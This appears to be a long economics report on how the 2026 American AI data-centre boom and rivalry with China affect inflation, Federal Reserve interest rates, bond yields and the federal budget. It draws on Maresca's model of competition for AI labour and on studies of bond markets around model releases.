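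Rivalry may also have effects that don't appear in budgets. Export controls keep some of the best chips from Chinese buyers, which leaves more for American companies while chips are scarce. Without the fear of China, politicians might also have yielded to local opposition or accepted stricter rules on AI, and these companies might have built less.

Companies might also have built elsewhere. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the United States and the United Arab Emirates are the two most attractive of ten countries for a data centre. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. China is not among the ten. If the US government had moved more slowly, the country might therefore have lost data centres mostly to friendly countries. In that case, the race has changed where companies build more than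 how much they build.

Rivalry between states probably explains less than half of the American boom. Customer demand and competition between companies can account for most of the spending, and federal money is too small to have caused it. Rivalry is a more plausible explanation for the speed of construction and for the projects that would otherwise still be waiting for power.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to stay ahead of China in AI, but they advise against spending public money on such a profitable industry. In their model, a company should be willing to pay at least double the American price of electricity to open a data centre a year sooner. A government that can shorten the wait could therefore ask for something in return, such as clean power, investment in the grid or a commitment to pay more tax.

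## American inflation and interest rates in 2026

American inflation was about twice the official target for much of 2026. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) had been cutting interest rates until December 2025, but began to raise them again. The data-centre boom contributed to both the inflation and the rate rises. Available estimates suggest that it directly added 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points to inflation, which is roughly a third of the amount by which inflation excluding food and energy exceeded the target. Rivalry with China accounts for only part of the boom's contribution.

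### From cuts to increases

The Fed wants prices to rise by 2 percent a year, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which covers nearly everything households buy. Officials also watch core inflation, which leaves out food and energy because their prices swing so much. In its July 2026 report to Congress, the Fed put total inflation at 4.1 percent in the year to May and core inflation at 3.4 percent. Total inflation eased to 3.6 percent in September, then rose to 3.8 percent in October.

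The Fed cut its main interest rate six times in 2024 and 2025. The last cut, on 10 December 2025, lowered the target range to 3.50–3.75 percent, where it stayed for nine months. On 16 September 2026 the rate-setting committee voted 12–0 to raise it to 3.75–4.00 percent, Rogers (2026) reported in *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*. This was the first increase in three years. On 28 October the committee left the range unchanged, although two of its 12 members wanted another increase. On 9 December it voted 12–0 to raise the range to 4.00–4.25 percent, according to *Fed raises rates by 0.25% to 4–4.25%* (2026).

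The Fed raised interest rates in December, four days after an aide to President Trump emailed its governors to demand a "giant" cut, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Fed unanimously hikes rates to 4%-4.25% and signals two more next year*. Fed officials' median forecast implies two more quarter-point increases in 2027.

Banks base many business and credit-card loans on a prime rate, which was 7 percent before the December meeting and normally moves with the Fed's rate. A shop that owes $100,000 at the prime rate pays another $250 a year after each quarter-point increase.

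### How data centres raise other prices

Computer memory is the clearest case. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make from the same silicon wafers as the ordinary memory in laptops and phones. AI companies' orders now take up a large share of those wafers, as Levin (2026) explains in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, and new factories from Micron and SK hynix will not open until 2027 and 2028. With supply almost fixed, prices have soared. Goldman Sachs economists found that some kinds of memory cost more than ten times as much as in early 2025, according to 杨 (2026) in *AI加剧美国通胀？*.

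Device makers have passed on some of this cost. In June 2026 Apple raised its laptop and iPad prices by about 15 to 25 percent, and a top MacBook went from $1,699 to $1,999 (Rugaber, 2026, *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat*). By October, personal computers and accessories cost 9.7 percent more than a year earlier.

The effect on inflation is larger than these increases suggest, because computers normally get cheaper. In *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, Mehrotra and Waugh (2026) report that prices in a category that includes computers and video equipment fell by 6.5 percent a year from 2015 to 2019 but rose by 12.2 percent in the year to July 2026. The category makes up only 2.4 percent of core spending, but this swing of almost 19 percentage points added about 0.4 points to core inflation.

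Memory is also expensive for countries that are not in the race. Goldman expected the direct effect on core inflation to peak at an average of about 0.05 percentage points in the euro area, Britain, Canada and other rich economies, compared with 0.36 percentage points in the United States. Most of the difference comes from the weight each country's price index gives the affected goods, so a German who buys a laptop may pay as much extra as an American.

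Electricity prices have risen for a similar reason. Data centres use about 6 percent of American electricity, and Goldman expects that to reach 11 percent by 2030. Core inflation leaves out household electricity bills, but a laundry that pays more for power may charge more for washing a shirt. Goldman estimated in July that data centres' demand for power was adding about 0.08 percentage points to core inflation. The effect was much larger in some states served by PJM, a regional grid in the eastern United States. In Ireland, where data centres use 23 percent of electricity, a report cited by Goldman found that they added about €360 in total to the average household's energy bills between 2015 and 2023.

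Steelmakers face higher demand from data-centre builders, but Horwich reports that they also blame data centres for raising their electricity costs. In October, Goldman put the effect of more expensive industrial metals on core inflation at about 0.05 points, according to 金十数据's *AI投资热潮正给通胀加压* (2026). The bank had not yet found a similar effect on building workers' wages in the states with the most data-centre construction. This makes it less likely that data centres have reduced housebuilding by outbidding housebuilders for workers.

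Software is the hardest category to interpret. It accounted for 0.2 points of Goldman's October estimate, the largest single part, but the bank thinks most of this is a measurement problem. For example, the official software category included flash drives, which became more expensive along with other memory. Horwich reports that government statisticians planned to remove them, starting with the August data. But some of the increase is real. In January 2025 Microsoft raised the consumer price of its Office subscription for the first time since 2013, and said the reason was a new AI assistant. Only customers who wanted the assistant got a better product for the extra money.

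### Share prices and consumer spending

AI also raises demand by making shareholders richer. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by 80 percent between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and late July 2026, led by technology companies associated with AI. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, told Horwich that people spend about 3 cents more for each dollar their shares gain in value. From this, he estimated that the gains add 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP to consumer spending each year.

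That is roughly $160 billion to $320 billion. Data-centre investment inside the United States is similar in size, so shareholders' extra spending may add as much to demand as that investment does. McKay's figure is a rough estimate, and share prices would probably have risen somewhat even without AI.

The richest tenth of American households own almost 90 percent of the shares and mutual funds. When they spend more on restaurants and holidays, prices can rise for everyone, including families who own no shares. This effect is hard to find in price data because it is spread across the economy, and Goldman's estimates for memory, software, electricity and metals do not include it.

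This effect could also reverse. An index of 50 AI companies fell by as much as 10 percent in October 2026. If shareholders lost $5 trillion, consumer spending would fall by about $150 billion a year at McKay's 3 cents on the dollar.

### Separating AI from tariffs and the Iran conflict

In a speech on 23 November, New York Fed president John Williams named three main causes of the inflation: higher tariffs, conflicts in the Middle East and elsewhere that disrupted supplies and raised energy prices, and the surge in AI-related investment (quoted in Sahm 2026, *Work to Do*).

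Energy prices also contributed to inflation, for reasons that had little to do with AI. The gap between total and core inflation, a rough measure of energy's direct effect, was 0.7 percentage points in May, during the conflict with Iran. Petrol prices fell after a ceasefire, but fighting had resumed by July, and petrol became much cheaper again in November. Revell (2026), in *Federal Reserve hikes interest rates for first time since 2023*, partly attributed September's rate increase to high energy prices.

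The government has largely exempted AI equipment from tariffs, which makes it easier to separate the effects of tariffs and AI on inflation. Mehrotra and Waugh compared price rises across other goods with the tariffs on each. They found almost no relationship in December 2025 but a clear one by July 2026. Clothing prices, for example, were rising by 3.5 percent a year by then. They estimate that tariffs added 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to core inflation, about as much as AI or somewhat less.

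A second study attributes more inflation to tariffs. *Relatively Untariffed AI Inputs Saved US Economy from Tariff Drag* (Heidelberger, 2026) quotes a Minneapolis Fed paper by Waugh and three other economists. In their model, tariffs alone would have raised inflation by 0.7 percentage points and cut GDP by 0.7 percent, while the investment boom supported growth and added "modestly" to prices. The model simulates the full effect of the tariffs, whereas Mehrotra and Waugh counted only the effect visible in core prices by July.

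Estimates of AI's own share are fairly consistent.

| Estimate | Added to core inflation (points) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman, July (杨) | Just over 0.2, rising to 0.5 by the end of 2026 | Memory, software and electricity |
| Mehrotra and Waugh, July prices | 0.4 | Computers, video equipment and related goods |
| Goldman, October (金十数据) | 0.45, rising to 0.5 by the end of 2026 and falling to 0.1 by the end of 2027 | Software, electronics, electricity and metals |

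The two sets of figures overlap a great deal, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Goldman's figure may overstate what households pay because it includes the software distortion. Both sets may understate AI's total effect because they leave out the spending of richer shareholders.

Core inflation was 3.3 percent in July, 1.3 points above the Fed's target. AI accounts for about 0.4 points of the excess and tariffs for 0.2 to 0.4, which leaves at least 0.5 points for everything else, such as energy costs that companies passed on to customers. The Fed would probably have had an inflation problem in 2026 without the data-centre boom, though a smaller one.

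The Taylor rule, a common rule of thumb for central banks, raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation. Applied to AI's 0.45-point effect on inflation, it gives an increase of about 0.7 points, more than the half point by which the Fed actually raised its rate in 2026. But officials don't follow the rule mechanically, and they often ignore price increases that they expect to be temporary. AI's effect was large enough to matter to the decision, but this calculation can't establish that the Fed would otherwise have kept its rate at 3.50–3.75 percent.

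The share due to rivalry between states is smaller still. If rivalry explained a fifth of the data-centre boom, its proportional share would be about 0.1 percentage points of inflation and a little over 0.1 points on the interest rate. The actual effect could be larger while memory factories are full. Chinese companies that buy memory on the world market also raise its price for Americans.

### Will AI raise or lower interest rates?

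Fed officials broadly agree that AI has made some goods more expensive. They disagree about whether the price increases will spread and whether AI will eventually let the Fed cut rates.

Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in 2026, has been the most optimistic about AI's effect on inflation. In a November 2025 newspaper column, which Levin quotes, he called AI "a significant disinflationary force" because it would make workers more productive. If wages rise by 4 percent and each worker produces 2 percent more, the labour cost of each product rises by about 2 percent. If AI raises productivity growth to 3 percent, that cost rises by only about 1 percent, and companies have less reason to raise prices. Warsh has suggested that the Fed could then lower interest rates.

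In October 2026, Warsh acknowledged a link between the surge in AI investment and inflation pressure (Almazora, 2026, *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move*). He also pledged to contain inflation (ABC News, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy*). A month later, he spoke at length about AI's benefits and risks without mentioning inflation (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). But he voted for both interest rate increases in 2026, so his optimism has not yet affected policy.

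Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson expects AI to raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", while investment is already adding to demand, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). Fed governor Michael Barr is also sceptical that AI will justify lower rates. McKay adds that AI's first productivity gains are unlikely to make data centres easier to build, which is another reason to expect a delay.

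Jefferson also argues that interest rates could end up higher even if inflation falls. Companies that expect lasting productivity gains want to invest more, so they compete for savings and push up the neutral rate. Warsh could therefore be right about inflation but wrong about interest rates. Cristina Arellano, another Minneapolis Fed economist, agrees that AI raises the neutral rate for now but thinks the effect may be modest. The neutral rate depends more on growth in consumption, and technology makes up about 15 percent of American output but only 7 percent of consumption.

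The Fed's own forecasts have moved in Jefferson's direction.

| Officials' median forecast | September 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fed's interest rate, end of 2027 | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Fed's interest rate, longer run | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Core inflation, 2027 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| GDP growth, longer run | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The officials' estimate of the neutral rate, which is the longer-run interest rate minus the 2 percent inflation target, rose from 1.2 to 1.4 percent. They also raised their forecast for long-run growth, which would make sense if they had become more confident about productivity. But the forecasts don't include their reasons, and a larger government debt could also raise the neutral rate.

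It is unclear whether the Fed is slowing the economy now. The middle of its target range for interest rates is about 4.1 percent. Subtracting the past year's inflation of 3.8 percent gives a real rate of only 0.3 percent, well below neutral. But borrowers care about future inflation, which officials expect to be 2.4 percent in 2027. Subtracting that instead gives a real rate of 1.7 percent, slightly above neutral. So the Fed needs to know whether today's inflation will last.

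Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, fears that higher costs are spreading from data centres to unrelated industries and that the whole economy is beginning to overheat, according to 金十数据. McKay thinks AI's effect could last longer than that of a tariff or a war, because companies may keep building for years.

Williams is less worried. In the summer he said the Fed should not ignore a lasting increase in AI demand, but by November he saw little evidence that AI, tariffs or conflict was causing broader inflation. Housing costs were rising more slowly, the labour market was not overheating, and people still expected low inflation in the long run. He forecasts inflation of just above 2 percent in 2027 and 2 percent in 2028. Sahm points out that his forecast combines falling inflation with strong growth and lower unemployment, so he can't be relying on higher interest rates to bring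 inflation down. She sees the rate increases as a precaution.

Williams's view fits the evidence on prices better so far, but it depends heavily on the new memory factories. If they open on time and memory still gets more expensive, AI demand is growing faster than he expects. If wages start rising faster, along with prices that data centres barely affect directly, such as those for haircuts and restaurant meals, Goolsbee's fear was justified. Even if Williams is right, many goods may stay expensive. Inflation measures how fast prices are rising, so a MacBook that stays at $1,999 adds nothing to inflation in its second year, although the buyer still pays the extra $300.

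Warsh's argument depends mainly on productivity gains, which have been hard to find so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI had raised the prices of data-centre inputs enough to affect overall inflation, while its effect on productivity still appeared small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. A San Francisco Fed measure of productivity, adjusted for how intensively companies use their workers and machines, has fallen since 2024. Horwich cites one finding in Warsh's favour: European researchers found lower inflation in industries where more companies had adopted AI, though those industries may also have differed in other ways.

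Rapid gains at software companies wouldn't settle whether Warsh is right, because information services make up only about 6 percent of GDP. His argument depends on productivity growing faster in much larger industries, such as health care and retail, and on companies there passing the savings on to customers. Jefferson's claim about the neutral rate will take longer to test. If borrowing and hiring stay strong with the Fed's rate above 4.5 percent while inflation falls to 2 percent, the neutral rate is probably higher than officials now think.

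## A model in which competition for AI raises interest rates

Interest rates could rise years before AI makes anyone more productive, because people save and borrow according to what they expect. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, calculates how far rates might rise if households compete to own the AI that will replace them. With moderate competition, the one-year rate in the model rises from about 3 percent to between 10 and 16 percent. In actual bond markets, long-term rates have instead tended to fall when companies release better AI models.

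### A race between households

The model is about what Maresca calls transformative AI, which changes two things on the day it arrives. Productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year, and AI takes over all human labour. The wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI that now does their work. Each household's amount of AI labour, l, depends on its wealth:

l = (k/K)^λ ÷ the average of (k/K)^λ across all households

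Here k is the capital the household owns when AI arrives, K is the average household's capital, and λ (lambda) measures how much wealth matters. A household with l = 1 gets the average amount. Suppose half of all households own twice as much capital as the other half.

| λ | AI labour going to the richer half | AI labour going to the poorer half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
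| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% |

At λ = 0, a household's wealth doesn't affect how much AI labour it gets, as if the government gave every worker an AI that earned the same wage. At λ = 1, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI labour. Maresca thinks the true value could be well above 1. The total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can get more only if others get less.

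Nobody in the model knows when AI will arrive, but everyone believes the same forecast. Maresca uses two forecasts, one based on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. The Metaculus forecast assigns a higher probability to AI arriving in the next few years.

### Why saving and interest rates rise together

In this model, interest rates rise even though households save far more, which would normally lower rates by leaving more money to lend. Rates rise because a household can either lend its savings by buying bonds or use them to buy capital, and only capital counts towards its share of AI labour.

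Let m₀ be the value a household places on one more dollar of spending this year, and m₁ the value it places on one more dollar next year. A household is willing to hold bonds when

m₀ = β(1 + r_b) × E[m₁]

The left side is what the household gives up by lending a dollar, and the right side is what it gets back. r_b is the interest rate on the bond, and β, which Maresca sets at 0.99, is the weight the household gives next year compared with this year. E means the average over two possibilities, that AI arrives next year and that it doesn't.

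The condition for capital has an extra term:

m₀ = β × E[(1 + r_k)m₁] + p(λ/k)S

Here r_k is the return on capital, p is the chance that AI arrives next year, and S is the present value of all future wages from an average amount of AI labour. One more dollar of capital raises the household's share by a fraction λ/k. The extra term is therefore the expected benefit of being slightly richer than others when AI arrives.

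Both right-hand sides equal m₀, so the bond has to pay more than capital does, to make up for the missing term. Suppose a household owns $100,000 of capital, future wages from an average amount of AI labour are worth $250,000, λ is 1, and there is a 3 percent chance that AI arrives next year. Another $1,000 of capital would increase the household's share by 1 percent, which is worth $2,500 if AI arrives. A 3 percent chance of $2,500 is worth $75, or 7.5 percent of the $1,000. If capital itself earns 2.5 percent, the household will lend only at 10 percent. At a bond rate of 5 percent, everyone would want to borrow to buy capital and nobody would want to lend. (These numbers are invented.)

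All this saving lowers the return on capital, since each new machine adds less to output than the last, and so the two rates separate. The gap closes once AI has arrived, because owning more capital can no longer change the shares.

Maresca's results for the first year are as follows. The model has no inflation, so these are real rates.

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
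|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

The top row shows the effect of expected growth alone. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that money now, so they save less, and long-term rates rise. According to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed made the related argument in May 2026 that a productivity boom everyone expects is more likely to call for higher interest rates than one that surprises people.

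Competition affects the one-year rate much more than expected growth does. Most of its effect appears by λ = 1. Judging from the equations, this is probably because households cut their spending to save more as λ rises, which makes each remaining dollar of spending more valuable to them and limits how much more they will cut.

At λ = 1, households initially save about 80 percent of the economy's output. Nobody gains from this, because all households in the model are identical and end up with the same share of AI labour as if they had all saved less. Maresca compares it to a prisoner's dilemma. He acknowledges that the saving rate is far too high for a real economy. Most people also don't plan their savings around an AI forecast.

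The assumption that bonds don't count towards a household's share is at least as doubtful. Someone with $1 million in government bonds could sell them to buy shares in an AI company, or use the money to gain political influence. If bonds counted as much as capital, the extra term would appear in both equations and the gap between the two rates would vanish. The rush to save would then push both rates down. The model is therefore better evidence that competition for AI could raise saving than that it would raise interest rates.

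### From households to states

Maresca's model has no governments, so applying it to rival states is an inference. Like the households in the model, states may want compute for the advantage it gives them over others as well as for the income it earns. With two states, λ = 1 and compute in place of capital, Maresca's formula gives each state a share equal to its share of total compute, which is the same rule as in Tullock's contest.

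A state that thinks this way will accept a low return. Suppose a government borrows $100 billion at 5 percent to build compute that earns 3 percent. It loses $2 billion a year, which officials may accept to avoid falling behind. A manufacturer who could earn 4.5 percent on a new factory would lose money by borrowing at 5 percent, so he drops the project. If the factory would also have cost $100 billion, the country earns $1.5 billion a year less from the compute than it would have from the factory. The government's borrowing also helps keep the rate at 5 percent.

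This effect on interest rates doesn't depend on Maresca's assumption about bonds. Households in the model pay for their capital with what they save by spending less. A government that borrows doesn't necessarily make anyone spend less, so it has to attract savings from other uses by offering higher interest. If it raised taxes instead, people would have less to spend and there would be less pressure on interest rates.

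Two large states also have a weaker incentive to invest than millions of small households. A household that adds 10 percent to its capital at λ = 1 gets 10 percent more AI labour, because it is too small to affect the average. A state that owns half the world's compute and adds 10 percent raises its share only from 50 to 52.4 percent, because it also increases the total. And savers around the world buy American bonds, so borrowers in other countries would bear part of any increase in rates.

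Economists have applied similar reasoning to companies. In a contest model in BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, the AI industry as a whole could lose money if AI disappoints. There is less evidence about governments. *Can AI Restore Fiscal Sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, mentions an AI arms race only as a possible cause of higher defence spending.

### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

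The lowest one-year rate in Maresca's results with competition is 9.85 percent. That is more than twice the 4.00–4.25 percent that the Fed set in December 2026, which is before subtracting inflation. Either few savers believe the AI forecasts, or savers don't expect wealth to matter as much as the model assumes.

A fairer test is whether news of faster AI progress raises interest rates, as it should if investors think about AI as Maresca's households do. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied the yields on American government bonds (the returns investors get by buying bonds at the current price) around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected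 bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news from bad. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer around the time of 17 of the releases, and yields fell clearly. They moved it further away around the time of the other 13, and yields showed no significant change.

To check whether this result could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. If releases had no effect on yields, a result as extreme as the one for the 17 good-news releases would occur less than 1 percent of the time when counting 15 trading days on either side of a release, and about 4 percent of the time when counting 30. A different test, which makes weaker assumptions about when companies release models, gives 3 percent for the shorter period and 12 percent for the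 longer one. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for the weeks closest to a release and weaker for the longer period.

One reason for caution is that neither Nvidia's share price nor the S&P 500 moved much around the releases, which is odd if the releases brought important news about AI. Another is that Andrews and Farboodi's sample consists mostly of closed models. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that long-term yields move in opposite directions after releases of closed models and releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The total effect of AI news on yields may therefore be smaller than Andrews and Farboodi's estimate.

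A study of model release dates would also miss slow changes in interest rates. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect data-centre builders to need large amounts of long-term finance for years. This borrowing could raise long-term rates gradually rather than on release dates. Rivalry between states would probably also raise rates gradually, so the bond evidence counts more against Maresca's account of savers than against the possibility that government borrowing raises rates.

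### Fear and other reasons for rates to fall

If AI news lowers interest rates, investors may be expecting less growth. Under a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have cut expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. They find this surprisingly large, and it is hard to see why better AI would make people expect so much less growth.

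Fear of losing one's job is a more natural explanation. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* argues that workers worried about AI save more as a precaution and that their demand for safe assets pushes rates down. The bond equation shows how this saving can lower rates even when average growth rises. Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year and, as in Maresca's model, values an extra dollar half as much when its spending doubles.

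| What the household expects next year | Average change in spending | Interest rate at which it neither borrows nor lends |
|---|---|---|
| Spending of $51,000 for certain | +2.0% | 3.0% |
| A 90% chance of $53,500 and a 10% chance of $30,000 | +2.3% | 0.2% |

The household in the second row expects to be richer on average, but it wants savings in case it has to live on $30,000. It will therefore lend at almost no interest. Households in Maresca's 2025 model don't have this fear because each ends up with an average share of AI labour, so AI's arrival makes none of them poor.

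A later model by Maresca, with different kinds of households, gives the opposite result. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI in this model moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may become poorer, so they want to save more.

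Andrews and Farboodi's own model suggests that uncertainty explains little of the fall in yields. But the model includes only uncertainty about the whole country's consumption, and a worker can fear unemployment while expecting the country to prosper. A better objection to the uncertainty explanation is that saving rates show no sign of extra precautionary saving, as Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) point out in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*

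Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron offer a more optimistic explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth would bring the American government much more tax revenue and only a little more spending, so its debt would become safer and investors would accept a lower yield. Lustig, Kung and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, after allowing for higher real interest rates. Congress could undo the gain by cutting taxes, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

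This may be part of the answer, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American government default around the releases. Yields on company bonds also fell after good AI news. Safer government debt doesn't directly explain that fall, but more saving by worried or wealthy households would.

### Why has the neutral rate risen?

A bond yield includes both the interest rate investors expect and a premium for tying up their money for years, and that premium can change while the neutral rate stays the same. Christensen and Rudebusch use four statistical models to remove the premium from the prices of inflation-protected bonds. This leaves the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, which is a reasonable estimate of the neutral rate. The models' estimates of its level differ by around a percentage point, but all four show a rise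 of about 1 point since 2020 or 2021. Surveys of forecasters and Fed officials show a similar rise, after a long decline.

To look for the cause, Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes that took place within three-day periods around different kinds of news.

| Period | Average change in the neutral rate, from its low point to September 2025 (points) |
|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 |
| Around 52 events affecting the federal budget | +0.23 |
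| Around 26 AI release dates | −0.28 |
| Around Fed meetings | −0.23 |

AI news lowered estimates of the neutral rate, so premiums explain only part of the fall in yields. The real yield on a bond covering years five to ten fell by about 0.6 percentage points around the same AI releases, but less than half of that drop came from a lower neutral rate. PIMCO likewise attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to premiums. Lustig, Kung and Paron's explanation, which concerns premiums more than the neutral rate, could therefore still account for part of the fall.

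Timing is another reason to doubt that AI drove the increase. Most of it came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. The data-centre boom may have added to it since, but the estimates stop in September 2025, before the largest increases in spending.

AI could still raise interest rates in the long run. BIS economists simulated the neutral rate in 2040 and found that it rises if AI makes the economy permanently more productive. In another scenario, it rises at first and then falls below its starting point, because workers who lose their jobs to AI buy less and companies lose their reason to keep investing.

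If the periods around the three kinds of news barely overlap, the neutral rate rose by roughly 1.4 points on the other days. Christensen and Rudebusch call this a puzzle. One explanation they suggest but don't test is geopolitical tension, which has partly reversed the integration of the world's capital markets. If Asian exporters and oil producers buy fewer Western bonds, Western governments and companies have to offer higher rates to attract other lenders. Rivalry between the United States and China could therefore raise interest rates even if neither country bought more chips.

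A more direct test would measure bond yields on days when a government announced an AI or chip programme in response to a rival. Christensen and Rudebusch's 52 budget events include the August 2022 signing of the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chip factories partly in response to China. However, they report only the combined effect of all the events.

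## The American federal budget and the cost of racing

The American government spends far less on AI than technology companies do, but it owes investors about $32 trillion, so even a small rise in interest rates costs it a lot. An AI race could strain the federal budget by raising those rates, even if companies keep paying for most of the data centres. Faster growth would help the budget, but only growth caused by the race counts as offsetting the race's cost.

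### What Washington spends on AI

The best official figures are for the military. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) asked Congress for $58.5 billion for AI and the command networks that use it, according to its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). It asked for another $54 billion for drones and other autonomous systems.

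| Request for fiscal 2027 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Data centres and other AI infrastructure (the "AI Arsenal") | 46.0 |
| Building AI into equipment, networks and office work | 6.8 |
| Command and targeting systems | 2.3 |
| AI research | 2.2 |
| Other AI and command networks | 1.2 |
| Drones and other autonomous systems | 54.0 |

The two requests total $112.5 billion if they don't overlap. But $85.2 billion of that, including all the money for the AI Arsenal, depends on Congress passing a separate budget bill. Without the bill, $27.3 billion would be left. The Arsenal money would cover several years.

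Much of this spending is new. The military's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the request would give it nearly $55 billion, according to WRTV's *Pentagon's 2027 budget proposes big spending on munitions for Iran conflict*. A budget line for the military's own AI infrastructure, which had no funding in 2025 or 2026, would receive $4.2 billion, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

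Even so, the full $58.5 billion for AI is only 8 percent of the roughly $730 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026, and less than 0.2 percent of GDP. *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove 2026) reports that analysts at the credit-rating agency Moody's found that spending earmarked for AI in other countries is also often a fraction of a percent of GDP. The analysts warn that governments also face less visible costs, such as bigger power grids and support for workers who lose their jobs.

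Rivalry probably explains a larger share of this public money than of the companies' spending. Deterring China is one of the department's four stated priorities, and a military data centre has no commercial customers who would have paid for it anyway. The drones are less clear, because even without the rivalry the military would want many of them for conflicts like the one with Iran.

### How debt outgrows an economy

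Economists usually measure a government's debt as a percentage of GDP, called the debt ratio. Each year the ratio changes by roughly

(interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio + primary deficit

The primary deficit is the budget deficit before interest payments, as a percentage of GDP. Suppose a country's debt equals its GDP, the interest rate on that debt is 4 percent and the economy grows by 3 percent a year, with both rates including inflation. The ratio of debt to GDP then rises by about 1 percentage point a year even if taxes cover all spending apart from interest. To keep the ratio steady, the government needs a primary surplus of about 1 percent of GDP.

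The United States has no such surplus. The Congressional Budget Office's *By the Numbers* (2026) puts the primary deficit at 2.6 percent of GDP in 2026 and projects that debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP to 120 percent by 2036. For now, growth slows the increase because nominal GDP is growing faster than the average interest rate on the debt, which is about 3.3 percent. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* describes projections in which this advantage disappears by 2031.

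The example below starts with debt at 100 percent of GDP and a primary deficit of 2 percent of GDP. The economy grows by 3.8 percent a year in nominal terms, which matches the 1.8 percent real growth and 2 percent inflation in the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). The interest rate is also 3.8 percent. Racing then adds 1 percent of GDP a year to spending, all of it borrowed, and half a percentage point to the interest rate on the whole debt.

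| | Debt after 10 years (% of GDP) | Debt after 30 years (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| No racing | 120 | 160 |
| Higher interest rate only | 125 | 180 |
| Extra spending only | 130 | 190 |
| Both | 136 | 212 |

With both effects, the government's interest payments in the tenth year are 5.5 percent of GDP instead of 4.3 percent. In practice, the higher rate would apply to the debt gradually, as the government replaced old bonds with new ones. If this took five years, debt after ten years would be lower by about 1 percentage point of GDP.

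The example assumes a much more expensive race than the one under way. One percent of GDP is about $320 billion a year, nearly three times the whole 2027 request for AI and autonomous systems. *Can AI Restore Fiscal Sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper by Ben Harris, Neil Mehrotra and William Overcash, estimates that an AI arms race would add just over $350 billion to defence spending over a decade, according to Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*. That is roughly 0.1 percent of GDP a year, which would add about 1 percentage point to the debt ratio by 2036.

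Higher interest rates could cost the government as much as the AI programmes. If rivalry added 0.1 percentage points to the rate on a $32 trillion debt, the government would eventually pay $32 billion more a year. The part of the 2027 request that doesn't depend on the separate bill is smaller, at $27.3 billion.

### Can growth pay for it?

The total national debt, which includes money the government owes to its own trust funds, passed $40 trillion in August 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that "we can grow our way out of that", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported. At a meeting of G20 finance ministers later that month, he called growth the only way out, according to Axios' *Scott Bessent's message to the G20* (2026).

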